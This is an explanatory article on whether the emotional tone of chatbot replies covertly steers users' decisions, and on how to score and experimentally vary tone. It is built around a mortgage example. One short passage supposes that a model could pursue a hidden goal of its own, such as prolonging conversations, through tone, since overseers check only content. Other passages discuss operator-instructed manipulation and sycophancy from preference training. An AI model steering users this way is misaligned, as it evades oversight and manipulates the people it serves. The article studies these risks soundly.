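# Emotional tone in AI-written text as a covert influence on users

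## What it means for tone to influence users covertly

The emotional tone of a text is the feeling it expresses through wording, punctuation, emojis and manner, as distinct from what it asserts. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on text to produce more of it) can give the same information in almost any tone, and people now consult them about money, health and politics. Researchers who study tone as a covert influence ask whether it changes what readers feel or decide without their recognising it. They draw on the psychology of mood, the philosophy of manipulation and the study of how developers train models.

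Take a borrower who asks a chatbot whether to fix the interest rate on a mortgage. The rates below are invented, but the arithmetic is right for a £200,000 repayment loan over 25 years. A neutral reply might run:

> The five-year fixed rate is 4.8%. The variable rate is 4.3%. At today's rates, fixing costs about £57 a month more. If the variable rate rises by one percentage point, fixing costs about £58 a month less.

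A warm one:

> Hi there! 😊 The five-year fixed rate is 4.8%, and the variable rate is 4.3%. Fixing costs about £57 a month more at today's rates, and about £58 a month less if the variable rate rises by one percentage point. I'm happy to go through it together!

And an anxious one:

> Oh, this is a nerve-racking one... The five-year fixed rate is 4.8%. The variable rate is 4.3%, for now. At today's rates, fixing costs about £57 a month more, but if the variable rate rises by one whole percentage point... fixing costs about £58 a month less!

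The content of a text is its facts, arguments and recommendations, including the writer's choice of which to include. All three replies contain the same four figures and no recommendation. Omitting the last figure would change the content, even though every remaining word would still be true. The greeting, the emoji, the trailing dots and the word "whole" belong to tone. Tone and content can never be separated perfectly. For example, "for now" suggests a coming rise, which is close to a forecast. Framing is also hard to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) mentions evidence that patients choose an operation more often when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate. The two figures assert the same thing but feel quite different, so anyone testing for tone has to decide beforehand whether to count such differences as tone or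 content.

Valence is how positive or negative a feeling is, and arousal is how intense it is. The anxious reply has negative valence and high arousal. A weary reply would also have negative valence, but its arousal would be low. Warmth, which is separate from both, is the degree to which a text leads readers to infer friendly intent. A letter of condolence is warm even though its valence is negative, and an advertisement can be jubilant without seeming warm.

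### How far the covert-channel analogy goes

The idea of a hidden path comes from computer security. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop a service program from leaking a customer's confidential data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the program can vary how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern by watching the system's performance. Lampson called such paths covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". The signal is noisy, but suitable coding can get a message through as long as the effect on performance is not zero.

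Part of this also applies to tone. An overseer who checks the mortgage reply only for accuracy would pass the anxious version. Lampson pointed out that a service which computes wrong answers leaves the customer with evidence, while a leak generally leaves no sign. Similarly, a borrower who received a false rate can point to it, but one whom an anxious tone nudged towards a fixed rate has no such evidence. Small effects could also matter in both settings. A shift of one percentage point in users' choices would be undetectable in any single conversation but would change ten thousand decisions in a million.

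The analogy fails because Lampson's receiver is an accomplice who knows the code and is looking for the signal, whereas the borrower is the person at risk and decodes nothing. Tone works, if it works, by changing the borrower's mood or impression. Unlike the load on the processor, tone is also an intended means of communication. People have always used language to convey feeling, and a developer may quite properly want a friendly assistant. Tone is therefore closer to what Lampson called a legitimate channel. Lampson's example was the bill, which the service's owner must receive a copy of and in which the service can encode a few bits of the customer's data. Users can also see the tone, so anything covert about it must be something other than its presence in the text.

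### What goes unnoticed

A borrower may fail to notice the tone, its effect on their decision, or the aim behind it, and can notice one without noticing the others. One borrower sees a chatbot's emoji and finds it silly, without realizing that it made them more comfortable with the loan. Another senses that the chatbot's anxious tone is making them anxious but assumes the tone is a quirk, when a lender designed it to sell fixed-rate deals.

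Readers seem to miss tone. For a study of fallacy detection, *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) had language models add emotion to fallacious arguments. It found that people often did not perceive the emotions in the text. In a first check of the models' output, human judges saw a different emotion from the one requested in 74% of cases. But that figure includes both cases where readers overlooked an emotion and cases where the model wrote the wrong one.

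Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) argue in *The affect heuristic* that people tend to recognise an argument as an attempt to persuade them, whereas an appeal to their feelings often works without their awareness. In the experiment they use as an example, people who saw only one used music dictionary offered more for a like-new copy with 10,000 entries than others offered for a copy with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Slovic and colleagues think it unlikely that the buyers realised how much the cover had affected their offers. This is a reasonable guess, but they report no measurement of what the buyers noticed.

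Philosophers who tie manipulation to concealment disagree about what is concealed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum equate manipulation with hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Radim Belohrad holds instead that manipulators hide their intentions. A teenager who nags a parent for a new phone is a problem for both views, because nagging looks manipulative but hides nothing.

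Covert steering by tone occurs when tone changes users' choices or moods and they do not recognise the influence or its aim. The term does not imply that anyone intended the change. Users who notice the tone can still be steered covertly, since they may notice an exclamation mark but not its effect on them.

### Where a tone could come from

Users cannot tell from the anxious reply where its tone came from. It could come from the operator, the company that deploys a model and writes its standing instructions (the system prompt), which users do not normally see. A lender, for example, could instruct the assistant to sound concerned about variable rates. In Google DeepMind experiments reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave a model covert goals through the system prompt.

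A commercial incentive can produce the same voice without such an instruction. Marketing has many precedents, including two that Slovic and colleagues mention: the smiling models in mail-order catalogues and a half-page cigarette advertisement that repeats the word "natural" thirteen times. Software may develop such an appeal without anyone designing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps those that raise purchases or engagement. Such an algorithm would keep the anxious voice if borrowers who heard it bought more fixed-rate deals.

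The tone might also be a by-product of preference training. In this training, the developer collects pairs of replies to the same question, and people mark the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a score, r, usually by assuming that people prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The developer then adjusts the language model towards replies with high scores, though some methods skip the reward model and use the comparisons directly. Suppose raters compare the warm and neutral mortgage replies and pick the warm one 55% of the time. The formula gives a score gap of 0.2, and training pushes the model towards warmth even though nobody asked for it and both replies give the same figures. The same process can produce sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. Unlike sycophancy, a warmer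 tone need not change a reply's content.

Finally, the tone could serve a goal of the model's own. Training might leave a model with an aim that its developer never chose, such as prolonging conversations, and tone would be a convenient way to pursue it if overseers checked only the content of replies. This origin is the most speculative and the hardest to establish, because an operator's instructions or raters' preferences could produce exactly the same reply.

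### When "manipulation" is the right word

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Rational persuasion therefore succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They consider manipulation a harm in itself, whether or not it changes anyone's mind or leads to a bad decision.

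By that standard the lender's secret instruction is manipulation, since somebody picked the anxious voice to move borrowers and hid the purpose. A tone that arose by accident from preference training is not, because nobody did anything deliberate. Whether a firm manipulates customers by keeping its best-selling voice depends on what the firm knew. On Michael Klenk's looser account, one of several discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators are negligent about whether their method of influence shows people any real reason to act. A firm that keeps its best-selling voice without asking why it sells would then be manipulating its customers, and so perhaps would a developer who ignored signs that training was making a model warmer. Other philosophers still require intent for manipulation and speak of "manipulation-like" influences from machines. For a model with a goal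 of its own, the answer depends on whether goal-directed behaviour in software amounts to intention, which philosophers have not settled. A tester who finds that tone affects users but doesn't know where the tone came from has grounds to report steering, but not yet manipulation.

Emotional tone can be appropriate when the feeling fits the facts. Chen and colleagues give the example of a burning house, where fear is justified. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem obviously manipulative either, even when they teach the viewer nothing new. Robert Noggle's 1996 account allows for such cases, because it faults an influence on the emotions only if it aims at a feeling that is inappropriate to the situation. In the mortgage example, a one-point rise would add about £115 to the monthly payment on the variable rate. If that would push a household into arrears, anxiety is apt and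 the neutral reply arguably understates the danger. The same anxious tone, with the same figures, is out of place for a household with years of savings, and nobody can tell the two cases apart from the reply alone. The encyclopedia entry also points out that anyone who counts appeals to fitting emotions as rational persuasion still has to say which appeals are fitting, which is very nearly the question the definition was supposed to answer.

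Someone might also argue that no particular tone is objectionable because every reply must have some tone. Defenders of nudges (small, deliberate, non-coercive influences on how people choose) argue similarly that a surgeon must quote either the survival rate or the fatality rate first. The entry's counterexample is a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse someone who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the closing door. This seems a good reply to an operator who instructs an AI to sound anxious. It has much less force when the tone is an accident of training, which is closer to ordinary jostling.

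### How a tone could change a decision

Before chatbots existed, psychologists had described several ways that feelings affect judgement, and these lead to different predictions about the borrower.

Emotional contagion is the simplest mechanism by which tone could influence users. People automatically mimic each other's faces, voices, postures and movements, and their feelings converge as a result, largely outside awareness. If a borrower asks whether to fix an interest rate, an anxious reply would make them more anxious and a warm one more cheerful. Contagion alone doesn't explain how either mood would affect the decision. The mechanism also transfers poorly to chat, where there is no voice or posture to mimic, only text cues such as emoji.

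Once a mood takes hold, people can treat it as evidence when they make judgments. *Mood as Information* (Schwarz and Clore, 2003) looks back on two experiments the pair published in 1983. In the first, participants sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room and described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, then rated their satisfaction with life. The experimenters had told some of them that the room made people tense and depressed, told others that it made people elated, and told a control group nothing. The sad memories had little impact on people who could attribute their feelings to the room. Blaming the room should have made no difference if sad moods affected the ratings by bringing sad memories to mind. In the second experiment, students interviewed by telephone reported more satisfaction with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones, but not if the interviewer had first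 asked what the weather was like. In both experiments, offering an explanation for the mood changed only the effect of bad moods. Schwarz and Clore had expected this because they thought people look for reasons for feeling bad more than for feeling good.

They interpret this as people implicitly asking themselves how they feel about a thing and taking their current mood as the answer. People don't need to connect the two consciously, because whatever they are feeling seems relevant by default. So a borrower unsettled by the anxious reply should mistake that unease for a reaction to the mortgage, and the effect should shrink once something identifies the chatbot's tone as the source. Read strictly, though, this account doesn't predict a preference for the fixed rate, because a bad mood should lower the borrower's opinion of whichever option they are considering. The mood could also have the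 opposite effect. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* cites an experiment in which an unpleasant room lowered people's satisfaction with life in general but raised their satisfaction with their own housing, presumably by comparison. A gloomy tone might likewise make a middling deal look good.

The affect heuristic ties the feeling to a particular option. Slovic and colleagues propose that people attach a sense of goodness or badness to their image of each thing, and consult it instead of weighing pros and cons. People who like an activity judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who dislike it do the reverse, although actual risks and benefits tend to rise together if they are related at all. In one experiment, information about benefits alone shifted judgements of risk, and information about risks alone shifted judgements of benefit. In another, time pressure strengthened the inverse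 link between judged risk and judged benefit. So if the anxious wording makes the borrower feel bad about the variable rate, they should think a rise in rates more likely and the £57 saving less worth having. Warm wording around the fixed rate should make it seem both safer and better value. These effects should be stronger when the borrower is in a hurry. However, the experiments varied the information people received, not its tone, so extending the findings to tone is an inference.

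Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Intricacies of the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, belong to a tradition that puts more weight on elaboration, the effort people put into weighing arguments. On the central route, people think the matter through, and the resulting attitudes last and predict behaviour. On the peripheral route, as *Central and Peripheral Routes* describes it, people respond to positive or negative cues associated with the issue without considering the pros and cons. A friendly voice could well be such a cue. The model therefore predicts that tone will matter little to a borrower who studies the figures, as most people with £200,000 at stake have reason to do, and more to one who is tired or skimming. But Petty and Cacioppo add that the same variable can act as a cue in one context and change how people process the arguments in another. An anxious voice might make the borrower read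 the figures more closely. This flexibility is realistic, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, because a strong effect of tone, a weak one or none would all be consistent with it.

Research on the affect heuristic gives less reason to think that care or knowledge protects readers. Slovic and colleagues surveyed British toxicologists about chemical exposures below a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. Of the 97 respondents, 95 still rated chemicals as riskier the worse they felt about them. Expertise did help in a study of financial analysts, who judged unfamiliar stocks by a general liking or dislike but associated higher returns with higher risk when judging familiar ones. Most people choose a mortgage only a few times in their lives, so they are closer to the analysts judging unfamiliar stocks, and tone may influence them more than the size of the loan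 would suggest.

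## How to score the emotional tone of a model's text

Before testing whether an anxious reply influences borrowers, a tester has to establish that the reply is anxious and to what degree. The options, from cheapest to most expensive, are word lists, trained classifiers, judge models (language models prompted to rate or label another model's text) and human raters. None of them separates tone from subject matter unless the tester sets it up to do so.

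### Whose feeling the score describes

*Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger, 2026) distinguishes between the emotion an author experiences, the one the author expresses, the one readers perceive in the author and the one readers feel themselves. With a chatbot, the emotion named in the prompt replaces the author's experience, and it is a poor guide to what readers perceive. In *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Lefever and Hoste, 2026), five models rewrote transcripts of YouTube reviews to express a given emotion, and five people then labelled the results. GPT-4.1 did best overall, but people saw contentment in only 47% of the texts it rewrote to express contentment.

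A tone score should describe the emotion that readers perceive in the text. What readers feel is an outcome, and it can differ from the tone, as when a user finds an anxious chatbot funny. If testers scored tone by how a text makes people feel, an anxious reply that left everyone calm would count as calm, and no test could show that an anxious tone fails to make people anxious. A practical reason to score perceived emotion is that people's answers vary less when they judge how speakers of the language perceive a word than when they report what it evokes in them, as Mohammad (2022) reports in *Best Practices in the Creation and Use of Emotion Lexicons*.

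### Word lists

One invented reply, to someone whose husband has just died, shows most of the ways the instruments fail:

> When one borrower dies, the other owes the whole debt. There is no penalty for a late payment this month, so don't worry about that. The lender will be delighted to send you yet more forms.

The subject is sad but the voice is calm. The middle sentence has two negations, and the last is mildly sarcastic.

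To score a text with a word list, a program looks up each word and computes an average or a count. The largest list for valence and arousal, *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025), scores 55,001 English words and phrases from −1 to 1. About eight people rated each term, and when Mohammad split the raters at random, the two halves produced almost identical scores. The older NRC Emotion Lexicon marks about 14,000 words for their association with eight emotions, and *The NRC Words or Warmth (WoW) Lexicon* (2025) similarly covers warmth.

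These scores are reliable for words on their own, but people read words in context. Suppose a list gives "dies" −0.9, "debt" −0.6, "penalty" −0.7, "worry" −0.7 and "delighted" +0.9 (invented scores). A text with these five words would average −0.4, the score of a rather gloomy text, even if "dies" and "debt" only describe its subject, "penalty" and "worry" are negated, and "delighted" is sarcastic.

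*VADER* (Hutto and Gilbert, 2014) adds five rules to a list of words rated for sentiment, covering such things as exclamation marks, capitals and negation. On tweets it reached an F1 score of 0.96, against 0.84 for individual human raters. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels. The negation rule should stop "don't worry" from being scored as negative, but "dies" would still lower a text's score and "delighted" would still raise it.

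Mohammad advises against using word lists on single utterances and suggests averaging over at least 100 texts, then comparing the averages instead of treating them as absolute values. Averaging only removes random errors, though, so if a hundred replies about variable rates all mention arrears, their average will still be too negative.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. A common source is GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments in which three to five people labelled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". A classifier trained on it gives each sentence a probability for each of the 28 categories. It can learn that "no penalty" is good news. But if it reads one sentence at a time, the words "yet more" are the only sign that the lender's delight is sarcastic, and it may well classify the sentence about death as sadness.

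*Beyond the "Feeling" of AI* (Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown, 2026) applied such a classifier to academic prose. The classifier rated a GPT-4o sentence about an approach that "exemplifies a necessary shift" as 99% approval. But calling a shift necessary is a claim, so the classifier was detecting content at least as much as tone. This is a problem for studying steering, because a text that recommends the fixed rate will contain more approval than one that advises against it, even if its tone is flat. The same classifier rated a carefully hedged sentence as 97% neutral. Much of the unease in the anxious mortgage reply came from hedges such as "for now", which a classifier like this could miss.

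### Judge models

A judge model reads the text along with written instructions and returns labels or ratings. It needs no training data, so a tester can ask it directly whether a text sounds anxious. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, tested four judges on 2,000 GoEmotions comments and on 2,000 sentences that people had rated for valence and arousal. The judges' labels correlated with human ones at 0.63 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people tend to express with the word "thanks", but at only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.06 to 0.13 for nervousness. Their ratings correlated with human ones at 0.49 to 0.67 for valence but only 0.19 to 0.34 for arousal. Arousal separates an anxious voice from a weary one, so such a judge could recognize that a reply is negative but be unable to tell whether it is anxious or weary.

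Three of the four judges also labeled too much text as disapproving and too little as neutral. So a judge scoring the bereavement reply would probably understand the negations but might find sadness in a voice that has very little.

Inoshita and colleagues conclude that training on the right data matters more than model size, because a classifier trained on GoEmotions came much closer to the human labels than any judge did. But the classifier had learned from the same kind of Reddit comment it was tested on, and the judges were all small models (GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open models with about 8 billion parameters). The study doesn't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

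Results on text written by models are more encouraging. Jafari and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's labels matched people's with an F1 of 0.74 on its own rewrites, against 0.49 on the original human transcripts. Some of that gain may come from GPT-4.1 using similar patterns to express and label emotions such as disgust or joy, so it seems wise to score text with a model from a different family than the one that wrote it. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) compared GPT-4o's ratings of 70 dialogues with the average of three people's ratings and found the strongest agreement for empathy and respectful tone.

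Adding more model judges is no substitute for human labels, because models can agree unanimously and still be wrong. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), three models checking passages for joy were unanimous 90% of the time, compared with 69% for three people, but the models' majority matched the people's majority in only 69% of cases.

### Human raters, and why they disagree

Human ratings are the standard for every other instrument, but raters disagree a great deal. All the raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of GoEmotions comments. The raters who labelled the rewrites for Jafari and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.38 to 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

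*The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli, 2026) shows that similar scores can result from quite different problems. Emotions overlap, so two raters who choose different labels may both be right. Raters also draw the boundaries between emotions in different places, and some use many more labels than others. Some disagreement arises only because raters left passages unlabelled. Of the three annotators for 1,677 passages of *The Old Man and the Sea*, one labelled 1,593 and another only 184. Raters may also agree that an emotion is present but disagree about its strength. One rater might read the last sentence of the bereavement reply as a friendly joke and another as a sneer, and a real widow could read it either way.

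The average of several ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly. If single ratings correlate at 0.4, the standard Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of about 0.77 between the averages of two five-person panels. Raters should also resemble the chatbot's users. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, and found that outsiders who shared the poster's age group, gender and race matched those labels slightly better than other outsiders did.

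### Keeping the subject matter out

Anyone describing variable rates honestly has to say that payments can rise and that some households fall into arrears. If those facts lower the tone score, the text will score as gloomier than the matched text on fixed rates, even when both are written in the same flat voice. The tester would then report a tone gap (a difference in tone score between a model's text about one option and its matched text about another) that came only from a difference in facts.

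One remedy is to instruct the rater: "Score the manner of writing, not the events. A calm account of a death is calm." People and judge models can follow this instruction, but word lists and ordinary classifiers cannot take instructions. Researchers should test whether a particular judge follows it, using calm texts about sad subjects and cheerful texts about dull ones.

The other remedy, which works with every instrument, is to score a reference text with the same content and look only at the difference. If the model's text is a summary, the reference can be its source. Otherwise, it can be a neutral rewrite. Rewrites also need checking because they may retain some emotion. When Jafari and colleagues had models strip the emotion from transcripts before adding a new one, GPT-4.1 left traces of confusion in nine of them.

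In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative, and a changed label counted as changed framing. On the reviews, three models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases and the fourth, Phi-3-mini, in 34.5%. On the interviews, the range was 21.9% to 26.2%. In the review summaries, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

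Comparing a summary's tone with that of its source controls for the subject but not for which facts the summary keeps. In one example, a customer calls a tablet fun, light and attractive, lists its faults and decides to return it. The summary keeps nearly all the faults but drops most of the praise, and its label changes from neutral to negative. This change in content could have happened without any change in voice. The labels, which GPT-4o-mini assigned, also mix content with voice. To validate the model, Alessa and colleagues asked it to rate the product in 500 reviews, and its answers matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. This shows that it can tell whether a customer liked a product, but not that it can judge voice, since a bad review such as "Broke after two days, returned it" can be written in a flat voice.

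A judge with 92% accuracy can also produce false alarms. If it mislabelled 8% of the reviews and, independently, 8% of the summaries, the labels would differ in about 15% of pairs even if no summary had changed the tone. Three of the models had almost exactly this rate. The true share of false alarms is probably lower, since an ambiguous review tends to produce an ambiguous summary and the judge may mislabel both in the same way. Comparing reviews with trivially reworded versions would show how much lower. Such errors can't account for Phi-3-mini's 34.5%.

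### Checking a judge against people

Suppose a person and a judge model each decide whether 100 replies sound anxious, with these invented results:

| | Person: anxious | Person: not anxious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: anxious** | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| **Judge: not anxious** | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, which sounds good until one notices that a judge that never answered "anxious" would agree on 75. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

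κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept its total for each label but assigned the labels at random, which here is 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.575. So κ = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) = 0.53. The judge that never answers "anxious" has a κ of 0.

Whether a kappa of 0.53 is good depends on how well people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which checks model replies for breaches of a rubric, reports a kappa of 0.71 between the judge and people, and 0.76 between people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which classifies how models respond when users disagree with them, reports 0.52 between the judge and people for one set of labels, and 0.54 between people. Neither study scores emotion, but 0.53 would be disappointing on the first task and about as good as can be expected on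 the second.

Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. The judge in the table raises 15 false alarms and misses 5 anxious replies. If it does this equally for fixed and variable rates, the comparison between them remains roughly fair. But if most of the false alarms come from texts that mention arrears, these errors alone will create a tone gap, so each option needs its own table. Kappa is also more precise with a larger sample. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.53 runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71 with 100 replies, and would be about 0.43 to 0.63 with 320, the number that an expert labelled for *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*.

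Human annotators should assign their own labels before seeing the judge's. In a small check with two annotators, *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found that when the judge's labels were hidden, agreement was slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer.

### A minimum protocol

1. Choose the feeling before generating any text. Ask raters whether the manner of writing expresses it and, if so, how strongly. Use verbal levels such as "slight" and "strong", since Choudhury, Kumar and Martin (2025), in *GPT’s Devastated and LLaMA’s Content*, found that people understood numerical emotion scales poorly.
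2. Pair each text with a reference that has the same content. Hide from the raters which model wrote it and which result the tester expects.
3. Have at least three people label about 300 replies, split evenly between the options. Record "no emotion" separately from a blank.
4. Calculate kappa between judge and people and between the people themselves, for each feeling and each option. Rely on the judge only where the two figures are close. Inoshita and colleagues advise against using judges without human validation for any emotion where the correlation with human labels is below 0.3.
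5. Include trap texts like the bereavement reply. If the judge scores it as sad, rewrite the instructions and repeat the check on new replies.
6. Run a word list over at least 100 replies per option as a cheap cross-check, and read the texts if it points the other way from the judge.
7. Publish the judge's instructions along with the make-up of the rater panel, the missing labels and the pattern of disagreement, all three of which *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) recommends reporting for emotion datasets.

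## How to change tone while keeping the content the same

A tone score can show that one mortgage reply sounds anxious and another does not. To learn whether the anxious tone influences borrowers, a tester has to change the tone and keep everything else in the reply the same. This is difficult because almost any rewording changes several things at once.

### The quantity to estimate

Let c be the content of a reply, t₀ a neutral tone and t₁ an anxious one. Y(c, t) is the choice a borrower would make after reading content c in tone t: 1 for fixing the rate, 0 for not fixing. The effect of tone is the average, over borrowers, of

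Y(c, t₁) − Y(c, t₀)

An average of 0.05 would mean that the anxious tone raises the share of borrowers who fix their rate by five percentage points. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one borrower, because each borrower can read the reply for the first time only once. But if a tester randomly assigns the versions, the two groups are alike on average, and the difference between the shares who fix estimates the effect. That estimate applies only to the content tested. An anxious tone might change a close decision but not an obvious one, so the tester should average over many scenarios.

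Comparing replies that happen to be warm with replies that happen to be cold can confuse the effect of tone with differences between the users who receive them. To use invented figures, suppose that 80% of first-time buyers and 40% of landlords choose a fixed-rate mortgage, whatever the chatbot's tone. The chatbot talks to equal numbers of each, and is warm to 80% of the first-time buyers but only 20% of the landlords. Then 72% of borrowers who got a warm reply will choose a fixed rate, against 48% of the others. This 24-point gap arises only because first-time buyers got more of the warm replies.

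Random assignment solves that problem, but the texts can still differ in more than tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also contain more typos, so comparing them with the positive texts measures the effect of typos too. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) describes altering single features inside a language model as it writes, but warns that even this rarely changes only the intended feature, because correlated features change as well. Comparing a model with a version trained to be warmer doesn't isolate tone either, since such training also makes a model agree with more false beliefs.

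### Rewriting from a list of facts

The usual method is to have a model rewrite one text in two tones. The tester first lists the facts in the text, which for the mortgage reply are its four figures. The list should also record what the text doesn't contain, in this case a recommendation or a forecast.

Rewriting models make predictable mistakes. *HyperStyler* (2026), a system for imitating an author's style, dropped content when it turned a long, dense text into short, reactive prose, and invented content when it made a short text more expressive. A tester should therefore expect additions in the anxious version and omissions in the flat one. In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026), a small Llama model restyled restaurant reviews reasonably well on average, but not in every case. Readers see individual rewrites, so each one needs checking against the list of facts. Both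 versions must include every listed fact and add no others. This check would catch the "for now" in the anxious mortgage reply.

Even a faithful rewrite changes things nobody asked to change. Reber and colleagues tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects its score from a reward model, which it shouldn't. One typo-filled review that started with a vowel scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos unprompted, which raised the score to −5.6. The score didn't change when GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again. Comparing the two rewrites correctly suggests that the opening vowel has no effect, whereas comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests a two-point effect. So in an experiment that compares anxious and neutral text, the neutral version should be a rewrite too, ideally of the anxious version.

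This method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unrequested changes in both directions. That is plausible for typo fixes but much less so for changes in length. If a model adds words when it makes a text warmer and cuts them when it makes a text cooler, the warm and cool versions will still differ in length no matter how many times it rewrites them.

It also helps to include a placebo, a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the tone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model they tested changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed almost as many, 14.1%, when they only paraphrased a sentence. People may be less sensitive to wording than models are, but without a placebo we can't tell how much less. Using several independent rewrites for each tone also guards against one odd phrase producing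 the whole result.

### Checking that readers perceive the tone

Readers missed the contentment in more than half of GPT-4.1's rewrites, which suggests checking whether a rewrite conveys the intended emotion. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Recalibrating the Compass*, a review of language models as research tools, are optimistic that suitable prompts can reliably produce specific emotional responses. They also ask researchers to document their prompts as carefully as survey questions, which lets others see what went wrong.

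*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice with 240 participants, gives a good example of how to check that a change affects only what it is meant to affect. It varied the style of the advice and its use of personal context separately, then asked participants to rate both on seven-point scales. Changing the context moved ratings of context by 2.18 points and ratings of style by 0.00. Changing the style moved ratings of style by only 0.51 points, so a lack of effect on decisions could just mean that few people noticed the change. It also moved ratings of context by −0.35 points, with a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.03, which is too wide to rule out some spillover. A tone experiment can run the same check by asking how anxious the reply sounded, and also how informative and how confident it seemed.

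These questions should come after the choice, or go to different people. In Schwarz and Clore's experiments, bad moods stopped affecting people's judgements once they had another explanation for the mood, and asking about the chatbot's anxious voice before the choice could give them one.

Dropping readers who didn't notice the tone undoes the randomisation. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) distinguishes the property a writer puts into a text from the property a reader perceives. Random assignment determines which text people read, but not what they perceive in it. Readers who perceive anxiety in a text may already be anxious, and may prefer fixed rates for that reason. The dropped readers may also be the ones on whom covert influence works best.

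### Measuring choices as well as opinions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether AI models could persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, in two experiments with 14,779 people. In the second, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few conditions, this is weak evidence that the effects are unrelated (the 95% interval for the first correlation runs from about −0.47 to 0.55), but it is enough to make measuring opinions a risky substitute for measuring choices.

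It is better still to measure decisions with real consequences. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity, knowing that the experimenters would carry out the decision. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5 and some with another person. Neither kind of conversation changed what people did. The two groups who received advice also stated a preference before the conversation, while the control group went straight to the decision. A tone experiment should ask either everybody or nobody for a first preference, since stating one may influence the final choice.

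### Chen and Eger's experiment

Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, followed most of this procedure and measured opinions as the outcome. They took 50 pairs of arguments from each of five collections: three of parliamentary debates, one from an English debate website and one of German arguments for short statements such as "sharks can get cancer". The arguments in each pair took the same side, but only one was emotional. They had GPT-4o remove the emotion from that argument and add emotion to the other, and told it to keep the style and length similar.

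Readers compared an argument and its rewrite separately with the same second argument, each time saying which was more convincing or that the two were equal. They didn't compare the two versions directly, because they might then have judged by their beliefs about whether emotion ought to persuade. If the emotional version beat the second argument but the toned-down version didn't, that counted as a positive effect of emotion. Five people judged each of the 1,000 resulting pairs.

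The ranking stayed the same in roughly 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In the parliamentary debates, positive effects outnumbered negative ones by eight percentage points on average. On the debate website, positive and negative effects each made up about 18%. In the German arguments, negative effects were more common than positive ones (30% versus 14%), perhaps because those topics call for factual evidence.

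A much stronger argument can lose some of its appeal and still win, so emotion may have had an effect even in the more than half of cases where the ranking didn't change. Not all of the changes in ranking were caused by emotion, either. All five readers agreed on only about 10% of comparisons, and a placebo paraphrase would surely have changed some rankings too. In closely matched pairs, random changes should produce about as many positive cases as negative ones, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone.

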